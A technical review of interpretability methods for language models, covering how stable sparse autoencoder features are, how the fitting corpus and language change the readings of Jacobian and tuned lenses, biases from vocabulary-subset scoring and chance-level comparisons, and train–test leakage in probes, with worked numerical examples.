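The dictionaries can match even when the reconstruction fails. Suppose, for example, that an activation has only two numbers and that two concepts occur equally often. Model A represents the concepts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and model B represents them as (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Both SAEs start with four features, whose decoders point along these four vectors. Training doesn't change the decoders, but the encoder for A learns to activate only the two features that match A's vectors, and the encoder for B only the two that match B's.

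Every decoder direction in one dictionary now has a perfect match in the other. But no features in A's SAE activate on B's activations, so it outputs (0, 0), with a squared error of 1. Always predicting B's mean activation, (−½, −½), would give a squared error of ½, so explained variance is 1 − 1/(½) = −1. Rotating B's activations by 180° makes them identical to A's and raises explained variance to 1.

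The 98% is therefore evidence that the two dictionaries contain similar directions, but not that the matching features respond to the same things. The negative explained variance is evidence that an SAE can't be moved to another model without changes.

An SAE can reconstruct another model's activations well even if its features don't pick out the same concepts there, so the high explained variance after rotation is weaker evidence than it looks. In a much smaller model that McCann also tested, SAEs reconstructed random noise almost as well as real activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, when the noise had the same average and correlations as the activations. A better test is whether a feature switches on for the same text in both models. Across the Pythia models, the correlation between a feature's strengths in the two models was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25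 to 0.44 after it. The rotation helps, but most features still behave quite differently.

It is also unclear why the decoders matched at all, because the fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and a random rotation should destroy any match. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated a dictionary for a model of the same size, no pair of features reached a cosine similarity of 0.7.

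One possible explanation is that McCann's SAEs all started from the same random weights. They trained on only about 65,000 tokens, so their decoders may have stayed close to their initial weights, as in the example. McCann doesn't report whether the SAEs shared a seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, shared one, which probably helped another study match features between layers.

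### Varying one step of the explanation at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues tested descriptions of features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They changed one choice at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), web pages, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random sets of 10 texts, taken from the 100 that activated the feature most.
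- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings.
- **Architecture:** a ReLU SAE or one of two relatives of TopK, called BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

Each experiment covered 100 to 267 features, and Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table gives the intraclass correlation of single scores, with features as the object of measurement. Each cell lists the figure for Pythia first, then the one for Apertus.

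| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description barely changed its score, except under fuzzing, which was unreliable throughout. Changing the texts had a much larger effect. The random draw accounted for about half of the variance from the five choices for simulation and over 60% for purity. Corpus was the largest source of variance for detection, at 60% for Pythia and 46% for Apertus. Architecture contributed 3% or less, except for detection on Apertus, where it contributed 15%.

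Some of the variation between corpora reflects real differences in how features respond to different kinds of text. For one Pythia feature, text from the Pile led to a description about bacterial infections, while code led to one about computer viruses, and both descriptions predicted the feature's activations well. A feature that responds to programming comments should score differently on Wikipedia. Researchers can allow for this by treating the kind of text as a fixed factor and reporting results for each kind separately.

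### Does the pipeline outweigh the architecture?

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices outweigh the SAE's architecture. The evidence is strong for single features but weaker for comparisons between architectures, which usually use averages. Features in different SAEs don't match one-to-one, so the architecture component can reflect only differences between average scores. The other components appear to include fluctuations in single features, which mostly cancel when a researcher averages over 250 features.

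The published averages allow a fairer comparison. For Pythia, the standard deviations between the average scores are:

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| Draw | 0.239 | 0.007 |
| Explainer | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Paraphrase | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Architecture | 0.077 | 0.012 |

Corpus and architecture have similar effects on the average detection score, so readers comparing two papers that used different corpora could easily mistake one effect for the other. The architecture's effect isn't negligible, though. On Apertus, average scores differed by 0.08 between architectures and by only 0.005 between draws.

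The draw of texts has a suspiciously large effect on simulation scores. The five averages for Pythia were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If each feature's texts were an independent random sample, averages over 239 features should agree to within a few hundredths. The Apertus averages follow almost the same sequence, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Perhaps each seed picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts, which moved all the scores together. If so, sampling separately for each feature would make the average much steadier.

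This shift also accounts for the negative correlation for simulation on Pythia, because Van der Ben and colleagues' coefficient counts a shift shared by all features as error, as a dependability coefficient does. They interpret the negative value as a ranking less consistent than chance, but removing the shift would raise it from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still poor.

Because the study changed one choice at a time, it can't estimate most interactions, such as whether one explainer does better on code and another on Wikipedia. It also used a single scorer and a single layer of each model.

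### How a steady average hides unstable features

Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one draw of texts, and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 on another. The average is 0.6 both times, but the best feature on the first draw is the worst on the second. Gains for some features cancel losses for others, and do so more completely as the number of features grows.

Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.18. The ten highest-scoring features from two draws had, on average, less than one feature in common, compared with about nine for two paraphrases of the same descriptions. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features from one draw is therefore choosing largely by luck.

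Checking that descriptions agree across draws doesn't reveal how much their simulation scores vary. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, although much of that range follows the shift that affected every feature. Its detection score was 0.65 each time.

Averaging over draws would improve reliability. The standard formula for averaging, applied to the detection figures, gives about 19 draws for a reliability of 0.8 on Pythia and about 52 on Apertus. That many draws is practical for a few important features but not for a whole dictionary. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, how they sampled texts, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Researchers should also report the scorer, because its effect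 is unknown here.

### Which uses need stable features

A set of features can be useful without being the only possible set. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not as a complete list of the features a model really uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues explain how unstable features can still reflect something real. Any two perpendicular arrows on a flat sheet are enough to describe every point on it, so two SAEs may describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. In a simulation with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one such plane, SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also described other SAEs' unstable features well. This supports the explanation but, as the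 researchers acknowledge, doesn't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

Removing a set of stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also more often about fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

SAEs can reach similar reconstruction quality with largely different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as training on 500 million, but only 2% of features closely matched those from the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. These percentages may overstate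 how stable features are across SAEs with different starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs shared starting weights.

A team that uses one SAE to steer a model or flag suspicious text can treat that SAE as fixed and test whether the steering or flagging works. The team would have to repeat the test after retraining the SAE, because the useful feature might be gone. Features can also suggest hypotheses to test with other methods, even if those features don't reappear in a retrained SAE.

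Features must be stable when they are themselves the finding, as in claims that a model represents a concept as a separate unit, counts of a model's features, and circuits built from them. Ghosh and colleagues likewise recommend explicit reproducibility checks in such cases. A high explanation score can't replace these checks because it measures only how well a description fits one SAE's feature.

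Claims that something is absent need the most care. One SAE can miss interpretable features that another finds, and Paulo and Belrose still found features unique to a single run after nine runs. Failing to find a feature for deception in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Searching several dictionaries trained with different seeds would strengthen the evidence, but it couldn't rule out a concept that SAEs of that design tend to miss. This is an obstacle for researchers who have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie.

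## Lenses fitted on a text corpus and scored on part of the vocabulary

A Jacobian lens's readings depend on the texts the researcher chose to fit the lens on, and its scores depend on the words the researcher compared. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has no random starting weights.

### What each lens estimates

The three common lenses differ only in what they do to an intermediate activation *h* before scoring words:

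- **Logit lens:** softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))
- **Tuned lens:** softmax(*W* · norm(*Ah* + *b*))
- **Jacobian lens:** softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling the model applies to its final activation. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their order.

The logit lens estimates nothing from text. For the tuned lens, the researcher trains a matrix *A* and an offset *b* for each layer, so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities on a corpus. The tuned lens therefore learns whatever in the activation predicts the output. For the Jacobian lens,

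*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over all texts and all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*.

The fraction measures how a small change in the intermediate activation affects the final one. The average includes later positions, so *J* also reflects words the model might produce later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model plausibly computes "spider" before "8". Since "spider" reliably leads to "8" on such prompts, a tuned lens can learn to output "8" at layers where the model has only reached "spider". The Jacobian lens instead estimates how slightly strengthening the "spider" representation would change the model's output in ordinary text, which often means making the word "spider" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, on a question whose answer was "red".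 The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, whereas the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

The corpus used to fit a lens can change its readings. Suppose that in English text, a small increase in some internal concept raises the score of "London" by 1 and that of 伦敦 by 0.1, and that in Chinese text the two figures are reversed. A lens fitted on only one of the languages will rank that language's word first. If the corpus is 60% English and 40% Chinese, the average increases are 0.64 for "London" and 0.46 for 伦敦, so "London" ranks first. A lens fitted on mixed text could therefore give readings mostly in the majority language, even if the concept isn't specific to either language.

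### How many texts a lens needs

Gurnee and colleagues fit their lenses as standard on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. They also fitted lenses on as few as one sequence and checked how often each lens ranked a known intermediate word, such as "spider", near the top. Ten sequences were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses, and more sequences helped only modestly.

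Outside researchers who replicated many of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B fitted their lens on 25 sequences. They also fitted a lens on four sequences for a model with 397 billion parameters. That fit took about an hour on eight large GPUs, and the lens seemed to work reasonably well in light checks. Using fewer texts saves a lot of computing because each text requires one backward pass for each number in the activation. He et al. needed about 11 GPU-hours to fit a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts, which implies about 110 for the full recipe.

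The sampling error in *J* is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. An independent test on GPT-2 medium confirmed this and found about four times as much error at layer 4 as at layer 20. Going from 100 texts to 1,000 would reduce the error by a factor of 3.2 but require ten times as much computing.

None of these figures measures the error from choosing one kind of text over another. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the kinds of text in the corpus and found no meaningful improvement, but they measured average quality. Two lenses can find intermediate words equally often and still give different results for particular activations.

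### Changing the language of the texts

He and colleagues tested how the language of the fitting texts affects a lens. They drew two separate sets of 100 English texts and two of 100 Chinese texts from C4, a collection of web pages. They fitted a lens for Ministral-3-8B on each set and applied all four lenses to the same stored activations from 80 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens.

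| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two English | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two Chinese | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100 | 85 | 70 | 65 |

These rates can be split into variance components in the same way as disagreements between circuits. If each top token is written as a one-hot vector, half the squared distance between two different tokens is 1, so the variance equals the disagreement rate. At layer 26, lenses in the same language disagree on an average of 3.5% of prompts, and lenses in different languages on 85%. The sample of texts therefore contributes 3.5 percentage points and the language 81.5, or 96% of the total. Language contributes between 91% and 98% at the other three layers, so adding texts could remove only the small remainder.

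The "language" factor includes other differences between English and Chinese web pages, such as their topics. Fitting one lens on a set of texts and another on their translations would separate language from these differences. The design also has only one source of text per language, so the low disagreement within a language doesn't show that lenses fitted on news and on novels would give the same readings.

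For Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues fitted only one lens per language at each corpus size, so the within-language component can't be estimated. They tripled the number of texts instead, which should cut the sampling error by a factor of 1.7, but the disagreement between English and Chinese lenses hardly changed. At the four layers tested, it went from 80% to 79%, 66% to 61%, 51% to 54%, and 62% to 64%. English and German lenses also disagreed on 27% to 87% of prompts, even after the researchers excluded words that look alike in both languages, so a difference in script can't be the whole explanation.

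The type of lens mattered about as much as the language. With the same English texts, the Jacobian lens and a ridge lens gave different results on 49% to 92% of prompts. The ridge lens is a relative of the tuned lens that fits its matrix by regression.

### What lenses with different readings share

"London" and 伦敦 are different tokens with similar meanings, so counting different top tokens may overstate how much two lenses disagree. He and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding, instead of on activations. This breaks each word's row into features, and words with related meanings can share them. If a word's row contains feature *i* with strength *z* and direction *d*, the feature contributes

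*z* × (*h̃* · *d*)

to the word's score, where *h̃* is the activation after the lens has transformed it. The feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, is the dominant one.

"London" and 伦敦 had the same dominant feature. When English and Chinese lenses chose different top tokens, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. On Ministral, the full lists of feature contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 for lenses in the same language and about 0.70 for lenses in different languages. For different concepts in the same kind of task, such as two capitals, the similarity was below 0.10.

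The 0.70 is good evidence that the two lenses detect much of the same content. But it is well below 0.98, so the fitting language makes more difference than the choice between two translations.

Training gave extra weight to words that the model predicted on English passages, so the features may describe Chinese words less precisely. As with other sparse autoencoders, another training run may also divide the same score among different features.

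### Claims that a model thinks in English

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of 小 ("small"). At intermediate layers, the lens showed "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" before translating its answer.

The top words alone can't support this conclusion. In tests by He and colleagues, the most common script among the top tokens on 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts was Latin with the lens fitted on English but Chinese with the other lens. This split was less frequent with 300 texts per lens and didn't occur on control prompts whose answers were the same in both languages.

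Gurnee and colleagues also have causal evidence. When they swapped the lens's directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This shows that the model uses something along those directions, but not that what it uses is specific to English. A direction for bigness in general would also make the model more likely to say "big" in English text, and a lens fitted mostly on English would label it "big".

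A better test would repeat the exchange with a lens fitted on Chinese, using its directions for 大 and 长. If the English directions changed the answer much more reliably, the claim about English would be stronger. If both sets worked equally well, a concept shared between the languages would be the simpler explanation. The result might differ between models, since some are trained on much more Chinese text than others.

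### A replication on GPT-2 and the wrong test

An independent replication compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on GPT-2 by the rank each gave to the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, its median rank was 220, against 221 for the logit lens. Fitting the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 small on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

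This agrees with the original paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching their own model's next-token predictions. They regard this as "a feature rather than a defect". If the lens shows "spider" when the next token is "8", a next-token score counts a correct reading as a mistake. The tuned lens is trained to maximise this score, which gives it an advantage.

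The GPT-2 replication also found that the Jacobian lens was worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead. This result is harder to dismiss because *J* includes effects on later positions. But *J* estimates which tokens a small change would make more likely on average, not which tokens the model will output after this prompt.

Calling a poor score a feature is convincing only if the lens could have failed some other test. Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test on six sets of prompts that each require a known intermediate word. The Jacobian lens recovered these words more often than the other lenses in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The GPT-2 replication didn't include this test. GPT-2 small may also be unable to solve many such prompts, in which case there would be no intermediate word to find. A fair replication should first select prompts the model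 answers correctly and then look for the intermediate word.

The replication also shows how word frequency can distort a next-token score. Both lenses add the same fixed amount to each word's score on every prompt, and this amount correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Removing it worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better at every layer, so frequency didn't explain the original result.

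Token frequency did explain another result. When the replicator set all but the largest 1% of the entries in *J* to zero, the Jacobian lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine tokens came first across the 60 prompts, and all were common filler such as commas. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well even if its output barely depends on the activation. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the offset *b*, which is the same for every activation.

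Researchers can check for this by applying the lens to activations from the wrong prompts. Whatever score remains comes from guessing common words.

The first few tokens of a text often have unusually large activations. On GPT-2, leaving out the first 32 positions when fitting the Jacobian lens improved its early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from a similar change in their model. The description of a fitted lens should therefore state how many positions were left out.

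### Scoring only some of the words

Scoring the whole vocabulary can be slow if a lens has to monitor every token a model writes. In GPT-2 medium, reading one layer this way takes about 17% as much arithmetic as the model's layers need for the same token. Reading five layers takes less than 2% if the lens scores only a fixed list of 1,000 words. However, a lens looks much better when words are ranked within a subset than when they are ranked in the whole vocabulary.

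Suppose that a lens ranks "Italy" 50th among 100,000 words, and the researcher compares it with 999 others chosen at random. "Italy" comes first if the subset misses all 49 of the words above it. The chance of missing any one of them is 1 − 999/99,999, or about 0.99, so the chance of missing them all is approximately

0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61.

Of every 100 such readings, about 61 would put "Italy" first, 30 second and 9 lower.

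Scoring on a subset of the vocabulary can reverse which of two lenses scores higher. Suppose lens A ranks the right word first on half the prompts and 2,000th on the rest, while lens B always ranks it 20th. On the whole vocabulary, A puts the right word first 50% of the time and B never does. In random subsets of 1,000 words that include the right one, A still scores 50%, but B scores 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%, because each of the 19 words it ranks above the right one has a 99% chance of being left out.

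Averaging over many subsets wouldn't correct this, because B's 83% is the expected result. Like any other facet, the vocabulary subset makes scores vary from one draw to the next, but its size also changes what the score measures. Ranking first among 1,000 words is roughly like ranking in the top 100 of 100,000.

The average rank can be corrected. If a word ranks *s*th in a subset of *n* words from a vocabulary of *N*, an unbiased estimate of its full rank is

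1 + (*s* − 1) × (*N* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

For "Italy", the formula gives 1 when the word comes first in the subset and about 101 when it comes second. These estimates average 50 over many subsets, but a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 70. The formula can't recover how often a word is in the full top ten, because a word usually has the same rank in a subset whether it is 1st or 50th in the full vocabulary.

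Scoring the whole vocabulary is therefore best when the result is a rank. This is easy in most research because the activations are already stored and there are only a few hundred prompts. Subsets make more sense for live monitoring, and researchers can check them against the whole vocabulary on a sample of prompts.

### How to draw a subset

If a subset is unavoidable, researchers should draw a new one for each prompt and score every lens in the comparison on it, so that an easy set of words helps them all. With a separate draw for each of 400 prompts, the standard deviation of 70 in the example becomes a standard error of 3.5 for the average rank. If all 400 prompts share one subset, their errors may be similar and fail to cancel, so researchers should repeat the analysis with perhaps ten subsets and report how much the scores vary.

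The subset must contain the target word. It should leave out other forms of that word, such as "italy" or the same word with a space before it, unless the researcher counts them as correct. The report should give the sizes of the subset and the vocabulary.

Random subsets consist mainly of rare tokens because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare. A lens that gives common words high scores will rank "Italy" above nearly all of them, whatever the prompt. To remove this advantage, the researcher can group the vocabulary by frequency and draw the other words from the target's group. The result then shows only whether the lens ranks "Italy" above equally common words, and the formula for the full rank no longer applies.

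Even when a lens is scored on the whole vocabulary, the scale used for ranks can change the conclusion. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) studied how Qwen3.6-27B represents facts it has to infer, such as the language of a passage. The main measure was percentile rank, the share of the vocabulary that doesn't outrank the right word. With 248,320 tokens, moving the right word from 25th to 1st raises its percentile rank by only 0.0001, whereas the logarithm of its rank falls from 1.4 to 0. The inferred fact was most visible at layer 26 by percentile rank and at layer 41 by the logarithm.

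Mazaheri also copied activations from one prompt into another to find where a fact enters the position at which the model answers. Measured by log rank, the effect at layer 39 was at least 17 times as large as at any layer below a window in the middle of the model. Measured by percentile rank, the ratio was only 1.1 to 2.7, too uncertain to show any difference.

A third, frequency-matched measure compared the right word's log-probability with those of equally common words. In one comparison, the model either applied a rule to a language named in the prompt or answered a control question in the same format. When the model applied the rule, the language of the passage was more visible by percentile rank (by 0.039) but less visible by the frequency-matched measure (by 1.26). Mazaheri treats this reversal as a warning about the measures and draws no conclusion about the model from it.

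Some researchers choose words by hand. Gurnee and colleagues measured whether a model suspected it was being tested by taking the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". The two target words are fixed. No others are needed for a claim about those two words, but a claim about suspicion in general should also be tested with words such as "hypothetical". The 100 control words are easier to treat as random, and redrawing them would show how much the score depends on which words are chosen.

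Subtracting control words also avoids an error caused by applying softmax to a short list of words. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if the list contains only violent words, at least one will always look likely, even when the prompt is about the weather.

### How much random directions explain

Researchers also measure how much of an activation a lens can account for, using the directions associated with words. An activation's energy is its squared length, and the share explained by a set of directions is the energy of the activation's projection onto their span, divided by the activation's total energy. Any set of directions explains some energy by chance, so this share needs to be compared with the share that random directions explain.

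If an activation has *d* numbers and is equally likely to point in any direction, each of *d* perpendicular directions explains 1/*d* of its energy on average, so *k* of them explain *k*/*d*. In Llama-3.3-70B, *d* is 8,192, so 200 random perpendicular directions explain an average of 200/8,192, or 2.4%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24 percentage points.

An independent replication on this model took vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephants" and projected them onto the strongest directions of a Jacobian lens:

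| Number of directions | Energy explained | Expected from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| 1,076 | 50% | 13% |
| 4,450 | 90% | 54% |

The lens directions clearly explain more than random directions do, but 6.1% is only two and a half times the chance level, and chance alone would produce more than half of the 90%.

The replication's 6.1% and the 6% to 7% that Gurnee and colleagues reported for concept vectors in Claude measure different things, although the replicator took the 6.1% as confirmation. The replication used the same 200 directions for every concept, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm to pick the 16 words, from the whole vocabulary, whose directions best fitted each concept.

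Picking the best directions raises the chance level. For a random vector, *d* times the fraction of its energy explained by one random direction behaves like the square of a standard normal number, which averages 1. Among 100,000 such normal numbers, the 16 largest are all above about 3.6, and their squares average about 14.8. If *d* is 8,192, the 16 best directions out of 100,000 explain about 16 × 14.8/8,192, or 2.9%, compared with 0.2% for 16 directions chosen in advance. The size of Claude's activations isn't public, so the exact chance level for the original experiment is unknown. Still, a sparse fit should be compared with a fit to a random dictionary of the same size, with the algorithm equally free to choose directions.

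Gurnee and colleagues did not report a chance level for the 6% to 7%. In a separate analysis of ordinary activations, they subtracted the energy explained by "a same-size random control set" and found that the lens directions explained at most 10% more. The control set could be a random dictionary as large as the vocabulary, or only as many random directions as the fit selected. For 25 directions and the dimensions used above, the chance level would be about 4.3% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

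This ambiguity hardly affects their conclusion that most of an activation's energy lies outside the directions the lens can match to words, since a higher chance level would make the lens's share smaller still. It matters more for their estimate that about 25 words are active at a time. They stopped counting when another word improved the fit by less than another random direction did. A random direction chosen in advance would improve the fit much less than the best of 100,000, so comparing words against it would give a higher count.

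A component's energy also indicates little about what it does. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another to change which item a model reported thinking of. Swapping only the small part that could be named with the lens brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of the same size to the much larger remainder. This evidence doesn't depend on the chance level for explained energy.

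Real activations don't point equally in all directions, so *k*/*d* is only a rough guide. If a few directions carry half the energy of every activation, any dictionary that covers them will explain at least half of the energy, whatever its words mean. A stronger comparison would draw random directions with the same variances and correlations as the activations. Another would apply one random rotation to all the lens directions, which preserves their number and the angles between them but breaks their connection to the model. Gurnee and colleagues used both controls elsewhere in the paper, so applying them to explained energy would take little new work.

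## Keeping fitting, selection and scoring data apart

The best 16 directions chosen from 100,000 explain more of an activation than 16 directions fixed in advance, even if none of them means anything. Leakage, which is any influence of the scoring data on how researchers fit, choose or tune a method, raises scores in a similar way.

Leakage usually shifts repeated scores in the same direction, so a reliability coefficient, which depends on how much scores vary, can fail to reveal it. Suppose leakage added 10 points to every score in the earlier table of three lenses and four corpora. The average would rise from 60 to 70, but the variance components would stay the same, and so would the generalizability and dependability coefficients.

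Leakage can even raise the generalizability coefficient and make the study look more reliable, because flexible methods tend to make more use of leaked information. If leakage added nothing to A's scores, 6 points to B's and 12 to C's on every corpus, the method component would rise from 35 to 143 and the coefficient from 0.90 to 0.97.

### Leakage in other sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types under three headings:

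- **Poor separation of training and test data.** There is no test set, the two sets contain duplicates, or the researcher processes the data or selects features using both sets together.
- **Illegitimate features.** The model uses information it shouldn't have, such as a record of blood-pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure.
- **The wrong test set.** The test data come from before the training data, from the same patients, or from an unrepresentative sample.

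Their main case is the prediction of civil wars. They found 12 papers with complete code and data, of which four claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older method. Those four were also the only ones with leakage. One, for example, had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After correction, the complex models were no longer substantively better. In one paper, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

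The 2023 paper counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that this is a vast underestimate. The total can't be read as a rate, because it depends on the fields in which researchers have looked for errors. Among the reviews that give the numbers of papers examined and affected, the share affected ranges from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a satellite imaging review.

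### Six routes in interpretability and evaluation

| Route | Sign that reveals it | Split that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test prompts share a template | The score falls on unseen templates | Keep each template on one side of the split |
| The fitting corpus contains test prompts | A search finds long matching strings, and the score falls after removing them and refitting | Remove matching texts before fitting |
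| The prompt contains the target word | A word search, or a method that sees only the text, also finds the answer | None; choose prompts without the word |
| The researcher scores an explanation on the texts used to write it | The score falls on fresh texts | Use separate texts for writing and scoring |
| The researcher chooses a layer, threshold or prompt on the test set | The winner's lead shrinks on new data | Use a development set or nested cross-validation |
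| A model's training data contain benchmark questions | The model does worse on new questions of equal difficulty | Use private questions, or ones written after the training data were complete |

Overlap between test data and the fitting corpus matters more for some tools than others. A Jacobian lens averages over its fitting texts, so one test prompt contributes 0.1% of a lens fitted on 1,000 texts but 4% of one fitted on 25. *JLD* (2026) uses such a lens on an image model to predict how different two pictures look to people. Refitting it on either half of its 100 images changed the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.0004, so a few test images in the fitting set would probably have made little difference. The choice of target layer mattered more. *JLD* still recommends fitting on images outside the evaluation set and using separate human ratings to choose settings and to test.

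An explanation of a feature can reflect coincidences in the texts used to write it. Suppose a feature responds to drug doses, and all ten texts shown to the explainer happen to be about hospitals. The description "hospitals" would fit all ten but miss doses in a text about farming. Testing the description on fresh texts would reveal the mistake, unless they all come from the feature's strongest activations, which may also be mostly about hospitals.

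### Ten templates, split two ways

Suppose a researcher has 10 templates with 100 prompts each, and trains a probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly. The model answers 70 of the 100 prompts correctly on each of five templates, and 30 on each of the other five. Suppose also that the probe has learned only to recognise the template.

If the researcher randomly assigns 800 of the 1,000 prompts to training and 200 to testing, each template contributes about 80 training prompts and 20 test prompts. The probe learns to predict "right" for the five easy templates and "wrong" for the five hard ones, and scores about 70%. Another random split would give nearly the same score, as would the average of 50 splits.

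A grouped split keeps all the prompts from a template on the same side of the split. The researcher trains the probe on eight templates and tests it on the other two, one easy and one hard, then repeats this until every template has been in the test set once. The probe was not trained on the test templates, so it scores about 50%, the same as guessing.

The right figure depends on the claim. The 70% is a fair estimate for new prompts from these ten templates, with the template treated as a fixed facet. For new templates, the estimate is 50%. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise don't count dependence between training and test samples as leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence.

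The grouped score is also less precise than 1,000 prompts would suggest, because it rests on only ten templates.

### A probe that kept a third of its lead over guessing

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper. The probe was meant to predict, from a model's activations, which of two replies a person had preferred. Its accuracy was originally 84.5%, but fell to 61.5% with a grouped split.

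The original data had two rows for each pair of replies. One was the preferred reply's activation minus the rejected reply's, and the other was the negative of that difference, with the opposite label. A random split often put one row in the training set and the other in the test set. Negating the input flips the sign of this probe's score, so whenever the probe classified the training row correctly, it also classified the matching test row correctly.

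Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. A second probe labelled each reply separately, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The two replies in a pair shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was wrong. It scored 21.75%, compared with 54.9% after the correction. Kirin had used the low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but has since withdrawn that evidence.

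*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports the same pattern. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244 when the data split separated pairs of nearly identical examples and 0.56 when it kept them together. An accuracy far below chance on a balanced test is therefore a good reason to look for split pairs. Kirin recommends a more direct check, counting the pairs with a row on each side of the split and confirming that there are none.

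A consistency check had missed another error in the original paper. A small network trained to compare the replies had learned to favour whichever came first. It scored 94.9% on a test that always put the preferred reply first, but 19.2% when the order was reversed. Kirin had swapped the order on 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two sets of scores, which seemed to show that the network was responding to the content. The check missed the bias because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation, and here the constant produced most of the accuracy. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%.

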